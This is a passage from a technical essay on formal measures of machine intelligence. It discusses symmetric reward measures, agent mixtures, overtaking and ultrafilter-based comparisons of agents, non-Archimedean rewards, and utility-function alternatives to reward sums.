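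Symmetry also has a drawback that Alexander and Hutter don't discuss. Any task that gives only one nonzero reward has no effect on the scores. Until that reward arrives, an agent has received only zero rewards, so it behaves the same way in the task and in its dual. It then receives opposite rewards, which cancel. This applies to a single game of chess with a reward only at the end, and to a puzzle that gives a reward of 1 when the agent solves it.

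A game of chess can affect the scores if earlier rewards, perhaps for captures, let the agent learn whether winning is good or bad. Deep Blue still scores 0 on every symmetric machine, because it chooses its moves from the position and ignores the rewards. Any chess program that ignores reward, however strong, scores no higher than a random player, even on a symmetric version of the machine that Alexander and Hutter suggest for measuring chess intelligence. The same is true of an agent that follows rules given in its observations without checking its rewards. The symmetric score measures only how well an agent uses reward as information about its goal.

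### Is negative intelligence acceptable?

Alexander and Hutter expected negative scores to be the main objection to their proposal. They answer that if intelligence is the ability to collect large rewards on average, an agent that collects large punishments should have a negative score. They also consider using the absolute value of the score. A person who gets all 20 questions wrong on a true-false test may know as much as one who gets them all right, since a guesser has only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all wrong. The absolute value also fits Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Alexander and Hutter call the two measures equally valid, the original score for performance and the absolute value for the ability to reach extremes of reward in either direction.

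However, the absolute value of an agent's score is a poor measure of its ability. Suppose one agent scores 0.4 and its dual scores −0.4. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide which of them to imitate scores 0, even though it always imitates a highly capable agent. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks ability. Negative scores are acceptable if Υ measures success at getting reward, but then a negative score doesn't indicate whether the agent is stupid.

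If an agent's score is known to be negative, its user can benefit from it by reversing its rewards. But finding the sign may be impossible. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter a computer program. If the agent enters one, the environment gives −0.51, runs the program, and gives 1 if it ever halts. Consider an agent that enters a certain program if its first reward is positive and enters nothing otherwise. In this environment it gets 0.5 if the program halts and −0.5 if it doesn't, and in the dual it gets −0.01. If these two environments have nearly all the weight, the agent's score is positive if the program halts and negative if it doesn't, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program halts. It is an open question whether some other symmetric machine makes the sign computable.

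### How an agent can imitate a coin toss

The averaging rule for coin-tossing agents comes from *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, which uses the actions in the history in place of a remembered toss. Let w_i be the probability of choosing agent i, and let P_i(h) be the product of the probabilities that agent i gives to the actions in history h. The mixture chooses action a with probability

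Σ w_i P_i(ha) / Σ w_i P_i(h),

where ha is the history followed by a. This is Bayes' rule for someone who knows that one of the agents is choosing the actions but doesn't know which.

Suppose one agent always presses left, another always presses right, and each has a weight of 1/2. The mixture's first press is equally likely to be left or right. If it is left, only the first agent could have made it, so the mixture presses left forever. Both agents get 0 in the alternation task, and so does the mixture. An agent that tossed a coin in every cycle to choose its press would get 1/8.

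The mixture produces each history with a probability that is the weighted average of the agents' probabilities, so its expected total reward over n cycles is the weighted average of theirs. With finitely many agents, the same holds in the limit if each agent's V exists, whether or not it lies between −1 and 1. The bound matters when summing over all environments, because it guarantees finite scores.

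The paper uses mixtures to strengthen the case for symmetric measures. Suppose a measure gives 0 to every agent that is its own dual. An equal mixture of an agent π and its dual π′ is its own dual, so it scores 0. Since that score is the average of the scores of π and π′, the two must have opposite scores. Anyone who accepts a score of 0 for all self-dual agents must therefore accept the full symmetry, including negative scores.

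Mixtures also show that an agent can't outscore every deterministic alternative by choosing at random after a given history. Its score is a weighted average of the scores it would get by always choosing one particular action there.

### One environment for the whole score

Mixing environments in the same way gives the hidden draw that Legg and Hutter described in 2006. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* defines a discounted score as an agent's value in such a mixture, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* proves a general theorem for undiscounted rewards, including negative ones.

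The theorem requires a stronger condition, which the paper calls strongly well-behaved. Every agent's expected total reward must lie between −1 and 1 after any number of cycles, as well as in the limit. If a measure is a weighted sum of V over such environments and its weights sum to 1, there is a single environment in which every agent's V equals its score. If the weights have a different positive sum, each agent's score is its V in that environment multiplied by the sum.

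Legg and Hutter's measure meets the condition, because a running total of non-negative rewards never exceeds the final total. But the mixture doesn't provide a practical test, because it isn't necessarily computable.

The condition on running totals is needed to exchange a limit with an infinite sum. The mixture's V is the limit, as n grows, of the weighted sum of expected totals over n cycles, while the score is the weighted sum of the limits. The two are equal by Tannery's theorem if each term stays within a fixed bound, here its weight, and the bounds have a finite sum.

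An agent's score can differ from its V in the mixture when running totals are unbounded. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, suppose environment i has a weight of 2^(-i). It gives a reward of 1 in each of its first 2^i cycles, −1 in each of the next 2^i, and 0 afterwards. Every agent ends with a total of 0 in every environment, so its score, the weighted sum of these totals, is 0. But in the mixture, the expected reward is 1 in each of the first two cycles. In each later cycle, the environments giving 1 have the same total weight as the one giving −1, so the expected reward is 0. Every agent therefore has a V of 2 in the mixture.

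All these environments are well-behaved, so Alexander and Hutter's measure includes them, and the theorem doesn't directly cover that measure. Admitting only strongly well-behaved environments would solve this. It would also preserve the symmetry, because reversing the sign of a running total that stays between −1 and 1 keeps it in that range.

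## Comparing agents without a single bounded sum

Υ and the measures built on it compare agents by first assigning each one a number. That step may not be necessary, because one agent's running total of reward can stay higher than another's even when both totals grow to infinity.

### Who is ahead in the end

This happens in Legg and Hutter's 2006 example, where each reward equals the agent's last choice, 0 or 1. Agents C and D both choose at random after cycle 5,000, so both expected totals are infinite. But by then D is 2,400 ahead, and it keeps that expected lead forever.

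Economists use leads like this to compare endless streams of benefits. Their overtaking criterion, as stated by Ord (2025) in *Evaluating the Infinite*, ranks one stream above another if, from some time on, its running total is always higher. D's expected total passes C's after 200 rewards and stays ahead, so D is better by this criterion. Legg and Hutter call the two agents equally successful in the long run because both have a long-run average reward of 1/2 per cycle.

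Geometric weights give C a value of 1/2 and D a value of γ^100 − ½γ^5000. D is ahead for every γ between about 0.993 and 1. As γ approaches 1, both values approach 1/2, which matches the tie in the averages. This tie appears only because dividing by the sum of the weights scales the values to lie between 0 and 1. Without that division, D's lead approaches 2,400.

The rule has to use expected totals. After cycle 5,000 both agents choose at random, so the gap between their actual totals in two independent runs is a random walk, and with probability 1 the lead switches between the agents infinitely often.

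Eventual lead ranks the agent that presses a button every cycle above the one that presses it every tenth cycle. It also ranks the slow learner S above the fast learner F, and would even if S took a million cycles to learn. It can separate agents that tie under Legg and Hutter's limit. If the Two Coins Game rewards only the first correct guess, every agent has an expected total of 1. But an agent that always guesses one head has a higher expected total after any number of guesses n than one that always guesses two heads, because the first agent's total is 1 − (1/2)^n and the second's is 1 − (3/4)^n.

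### Pairs that eventual lead leaves unranked

Sometimes neither agent stays ahead. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) gives an example in which only the first choice matters. One option produces the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and the other produces c, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The first option's lead is 2 − c after an odd number of rewards and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead changes sign with every reward, so the rule can't rank the two options.

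Both options have a long-run average of 1, so they tie on that measure, and they would still tie if c were a million. A compromise is to average the lead over time. If c = 0.5, the lead alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, and its average tends to 0.5 in favour of the first option. Jonsson shows that this averaged lead works well for tasks with finitely many states and actions, where it can rank any two agents that choose their actions based only on the current state.

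In Legg and Hutter's setting, agents and environments can depend on the whole history, and even the averaged lead can fail to converge. For example, Hutter's reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on can be compared with a steady reward of 1/2 per cycle. After 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 cycles, the sequence's lead is 0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −2.5 and 5.5. The swings in the lead keep growing, and so do the swings in its average.

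| Pair | Eventual lead | Long-run average | Averaged lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | D | Tie | D, by 2,400 |
| F and S | S | S | S |
| Jonsson's two options, c = 0.5 | Unranked | Tie | First option, by 0.5 |
| Doubling runs and a steady 1/2 | Unranked | The runs have no average | Unranked |

Jonsson points out that no explicit ranking can compare all streams of 0s and 1s while meeting two modest conditions: more reward in one cycle and no less in any other is an improvement, and swapping the rewards of two cycles makes no difference. Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings of this kind exist. But *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) cites Basu and Mitra's result that no utility function, which would give each stream a real-valued score, can represent them.

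Any real-valued score for all reward streams must therefore break one of the conditions. Discounting breaks the second because it weights cycles differently. The long-run average breaks the first because improvements in a finite number of cycles don't change it. Legg and Hutter's V can satisfy both because their limit on total reward leaves only streams with finite sums, where every extra reward raises the sum and the order of the rewards doesn't affect it.

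### From one environment to all of them

Eventual lead compares two agents in one environment, and each agent will usually do better in some environments than in others. To compare them across all computable environments with rewards from 0 to 1, we could still weight each environment by 2^(-K) and add up the expected rewards from the first n cycles. The sum is at most n, so it is finite without any limit on total reward, and we can ask which agent is ahead for all large n. An environment that gives 1 in every cycle is no longer a problem, because it adds the same amount to both agents' sums.

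This comparison still depends on the reference machine, and the lead may keep switching between the agents. Environments that start giving rewards only after 10, 100 or 1,000 cycles could favour the two agents alternately, as the doubling runs do within a single environment.

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander removes the weights as well by treating the comparison as an election. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that gets the higher total reward there, or for a tie if the totals are equal. An ordinary majority isn't defined for infinitely many environments, because both agents may win infinitely many votes. The election therefore needs a rule for deciding which sets of environments are large enough to win.

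An ultrafilter is a collection of winning sets that follows four rules:

1. The empty set doesn't win.
2. If a set wins, every larger set that contains it also wins.
3. For any set, either it or the set of all the other environments wins.
4. If two sets win, their overlap also wins.

An ordinary majority among an odd number of voters would satisfy the first three rules but not the fourth. Among three voters, the first and second form a majority, and so do the second and third, but only the second voter belongs to both. Under the fourth rule, that voter would decide every election. For any finite number of voters, the four rules produce such a dictator, in line with Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory.

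The fourth rule prevents cycles. Suppose agent X beats agent Y in one winning set of environments, and Y beats Z in another. In the environments the two sets share, X beats Y and Y beats Z, so X beats Z. If this overlap is also a winning set, X ranks above Z overall.

When there are infinitely many voters, there need not be a dictator. An ultrafilter is free if no single environment forms a winning set. The third rule then implies that every set leaving out just one environment wins, and the fourth extends this to every set leaving out finitely many.

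### What voting gains and loses

Alexander proves that an ultrafilter ranks every pair of agents, allowing ties, and that the ranking has no cycles. The ranking uses neither Kolmogorov complexity nor a sum over environments. Reward scale doesn't affect it, because multiplying an environment's rewards by 1,000 doesn't change which agent earns more there. A maze that gives 1 for a solution and a puzzle that gives 0.001 therefore count equally.

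The method also allows a theorem about teams of two agents in which one member plays whenever the first observation is an even number and the other plays whenever it is odd. If each member of one team outranks its counterpart in another, the first team outranks the second. This is because the ultrafilter contains either the set of environments that open with an even number or the set of all the others, so only one member of each team affects the comparison.

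The paper does not settle whether Υ has this property, but a counterexample is easy to build. The table splits each agent's score by the first observation.

| Agent | Score from even openings | Score from odd openings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| A's rival | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B's rival | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A and B each beat their rivals, but as a team, with A playing the even openings, they score 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, while the rivals' team scores 0.40. Υ depends on the size of each win, so an agent's high score can come from environments in which its team never uses it.

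One drawback of ignoring the size of a win is that a lead of 10,000 in one environment counts for no more than a lead of 0.00001 in another. Alexander defends this by noting that every environment has copies with larger and smaller rewards, so the raw numbers mean little. That is a fair answer for differences between environments, but the ranking still doesn't show whether one agent is slightly or vastly better than another.

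Alexander also objects that Υ depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits. A free ultrafilter goes to the opposite extreme, because no finite set of environments can affect the result. An agent that does better in the simplest million environments and worse in all the rest therefore loses.

The biggest drawback is that the ranking can depend on the choice of ultrafilter. If one agent does better in the even-numbered environments on a list and another in the odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others the second. Such disagreement is typical. Suppose the list includes every computable environment, and two deterministic agents act differently after some history they could both produce. Infinitely many environments reproduce that history and then reward only the first agent's next action, one with a reward of 1/2, another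 with 1/3, another with 1/4 and so on. Infinitely many others reward only the second agent's. Every infinite set belongs to some free ultrafilter, so either agent can rank higher, depending on the ultrafilter chosen.

Reference machines cause the same problem for Υ, but a tester can write down which machine the test uses, whereas nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. The usual proofs that one exists rely on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain selections are possible but gives no method for making them. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (Fatalini and Serafin, 2026) shows that a free ultrafilter requires stronger assumptions than a complete ranking of infinite utility streams. Some versions of set theory contain such a ranking but no free ultrafilter.

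Alexander accepts the arbitrariness and treats the ultrafilter as a single parameter that absorbs all the others, including time preference. For example, it could favour environments whose rewards shrink exponentially. This is tidy, but the choice between short-term and long-term reward still has to be made, and it is now harder to see. The comparators are useful for proving theorems about intelligence, but they can't be used to determine which of two actual agents is better.

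### Whether totals must still exist

Voting still relies on total rewards. Alexander's paper allows only environments in which every agent's total reward converges. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) extends the method to random agents and environments, and requires every agent's expected total reward to exist as a real number.

But the totals no longer need a common ceiling. Environments with total rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on made Υ infinite, but here each gets one vote. The task that separates C from D is still inadmissible because its totals are infinite. Alexander says the results would hold without the restriction to finite totals, but the mathematics would be more tedious.

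One way to lift it is to use an ultrafilter on the cycles too. Ord does this for single streams with hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite ones. He writes ω for the total of a stream that gives 1 in every cycle. C's expected total is then ω/2 and D's is ω/2 + 2,400, so this method keeps the size of D's lead, which voting discards.

In Ord's approach, one stream has a higher hyperreal total than another under every free ultrafilter exactly when its running total eventually stays ahead. Any other strict ranking depends on which ultrafilter one picks. For Jonsson's two options with c between 0 and 2, the ranking depends on whether the ultrafilter selects the odd-numbered or the even-numbered cycles. Picking an ultrafilter fills such gaps in the ranking, but does so arbitrarily.

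### Can real numbers represent every reward?

The kind of number allowed as a reward also affects what an environment can express. Alexander and Pedersen give a simple case in which every reward is a whole number. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic agent's total is then also a whole number if it converges. Agents that toss a coin to choose between two others can have expected totals of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, which keep rising but stay below 3/4. No translation into deterministic agents and environments can preserve this order, because whole numbers can't rise forever and stay below another whole number.

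Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, makes a similar argument against real-valued rewards. Suppose one reward counts as significantly larger than another if it is larger by at least r, for some fixed r above 0. If each reward in an infinite sequence is significantly larger than the one before, the rewards eventually exceed any given real number. This is a form of the Archimedean property, which says that any positive real number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other real number.

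Suppose an agent composes songs and is rewarded for their beauty. There might be an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. Real-valued rewards cannot represent this. If the first song earns 0, the best song earns 1, and each step adds at least 0.01, then after a hundred steps a song in the series already earns as much as the best one.

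Musical beauty may not work like this, so Alexander also gives a mathematical example. It uses a series of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Each later theory adds an axiom saying that the previous theory is consistent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, each theory is stronger than the one before. A further theory asserting that all of them together are consistent is stronger than every theory in the series. An agent could submit such theories with proofs of their consistency and earn rewards according to their strength. Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards probably won't lead to artificial general intelligence, since a general agent should at least be able to attempt this task.

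Alexander uses an example with two buttons to answer the objection that a very large number is as good as infinity in practice. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we replace infinity with a million. After press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would earn more in that time, so the approximation eventually leads the agent to the wrong button. Making the blue rewards grow would prevent this, but only because the designer already knows that blue is the right button.

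A more serious objection is that real numbers can preserve the order of the songs if the steps between rewards can shrink. The songs in the series could earn 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the best song could earn 1. Any countable ranking fits between 0 and 1. Alexander acknowledges that diminishing returns can preserve the order, so the impossibility depends on requiring a fixed minimum step.

That requirement matters when an agent takes risks. With these rewards, the tenth song earns about 0.999, so an agent prefers it to a gamble with a 99% chance of the best song and a 1% chance of nothing. Someone who thinks the best song is incomparably better would accept the gamble. The argument therefore succeeds only if some goals are worth almost any risk. If rewards can be infinite, an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite reward beats every finite reward, a related implication that Ord calls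 fanaticism. Rejecting such goals is at least as natural as rejecting real-valued rewards.

Even without infinite values, Legg and Hutter's limit forces the score differences between successive agents to shrink in any endless series of improving agents. Υ lies between 0 and 1, so a series in which each agent scores at least 0.01 more than the one before can have at most 100 increases. Alexander suggests that intelligence itself may be non-Archimedean, with an endless series of agents, each significantly smarter than the last, and another agent smarter than all of them. Υ could still rank such agents correctly, but the differences between their scores would be misleadingly small.

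Alexander proposes either replacing rewards with direct preferences between outcomes or using larger number systems, of which he finds the surreal numbers most promising. With either change, Υ could no longer be computed as a sum of real numbers. The election would still work, because it depends only on which agent did better in each environment.

### Utility functions in place of reward sums

Wyeth and Hutter still measure an agent's success with a real number, but they don't require that number to be a sum of rewards. Their utility function assigns a number to a whole history, and environments need not give rewards. Discounted reward is one possible utility function. An agent's value is its expected utility over the histories it could produce.

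For instance, let the utility be 1 if a lighthouse lamp never goes out and 0 if it ever does. Rewards that are never negative can't add up to this utility. If they total 1 when the lamp stays lit forever, their sum must already be close to 1 after finitely many nights, and it can't fall back to 0 if the lamp then goes out. The goal is simple to express as a utility, whose expected value is the probability that the lamp never goes out. An agent that keeps the lamp lit forever with probability 0.9 ranks above one that does so with probability 0.6.

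Expected utility exists and is finite if the utility function is bounded and the probabilities of all histories sum to 1. In AIXI's mixture, they can sum to less than 1 because the mixture includes programs that may stop producing observations, and no algorithm can filter them out. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the interaction ends, in which case finite histories need utilities too, or as ignorance about what comes next. For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which in effect assumes the worst possible continuation.

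Whether an ended interaction is treated as giving zero reward or an unknown reward can change which agent ranks higher. In one of their examples, an agent chooses 1 or 2 in each cycle and receives a reward equal to its choice, but each choice of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always chooses 1 has a value of 1. If an ended interaction gives no more reward, always choosing 2 has a value of 2/3. If the missing rewards are unknown but can only be 1 or 2, the worst continuation gives 1 per cycle, and always choosing 2 has a value of at least 4/3. The two treatments agree when the lowest possible reward is 0.

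Boundedness is enough to compare two given agents, but it doesn't guarantee that a best agent exists, and the waiting environment has none. Wyeth and Hutter also require continuity to guarantee one, which means that the gap between the best and worst utilities that could still follow a history must shrink to 0 as the history gets longer.

Continuity guarantees that a best agent exists, but a best agent can sometimes exist without it. The lighthouse utility isn't continuous, since the lamp can fail after any number of nights. But if there are finitely many actions and perceptions, some agent has the highest possible chance of keeping the lamp lit. This is because the chance of success through night n depends on only finitely many choices and never rises as n grows. Those two facts are enough for a maximum to exist.

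General utilities also change what a comparison measures. If the utility function is fixed and environments give no rewards, the agent's goal must be built in, a design Legg and Hutter rejected. Ranking agents by expected utility then measures how well they achieve that goal, and even a very capable agent built for another goal may do badly.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can still approximate an agent's expected utility from below when a Choquet integral defines it, and can do the same for the highest expected utility any agent could achieve. They assume that the utility function is continuous and never negative, and that a program can approximate both it and the probabilities of histories from below. Approximation from below doesn't make comparisons between agents computable. If the program has so far found that one agent's value is at least 0.30 and another's is at least 0.35,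 either figure may still rise, and the program may never be able to tell which agent is better.
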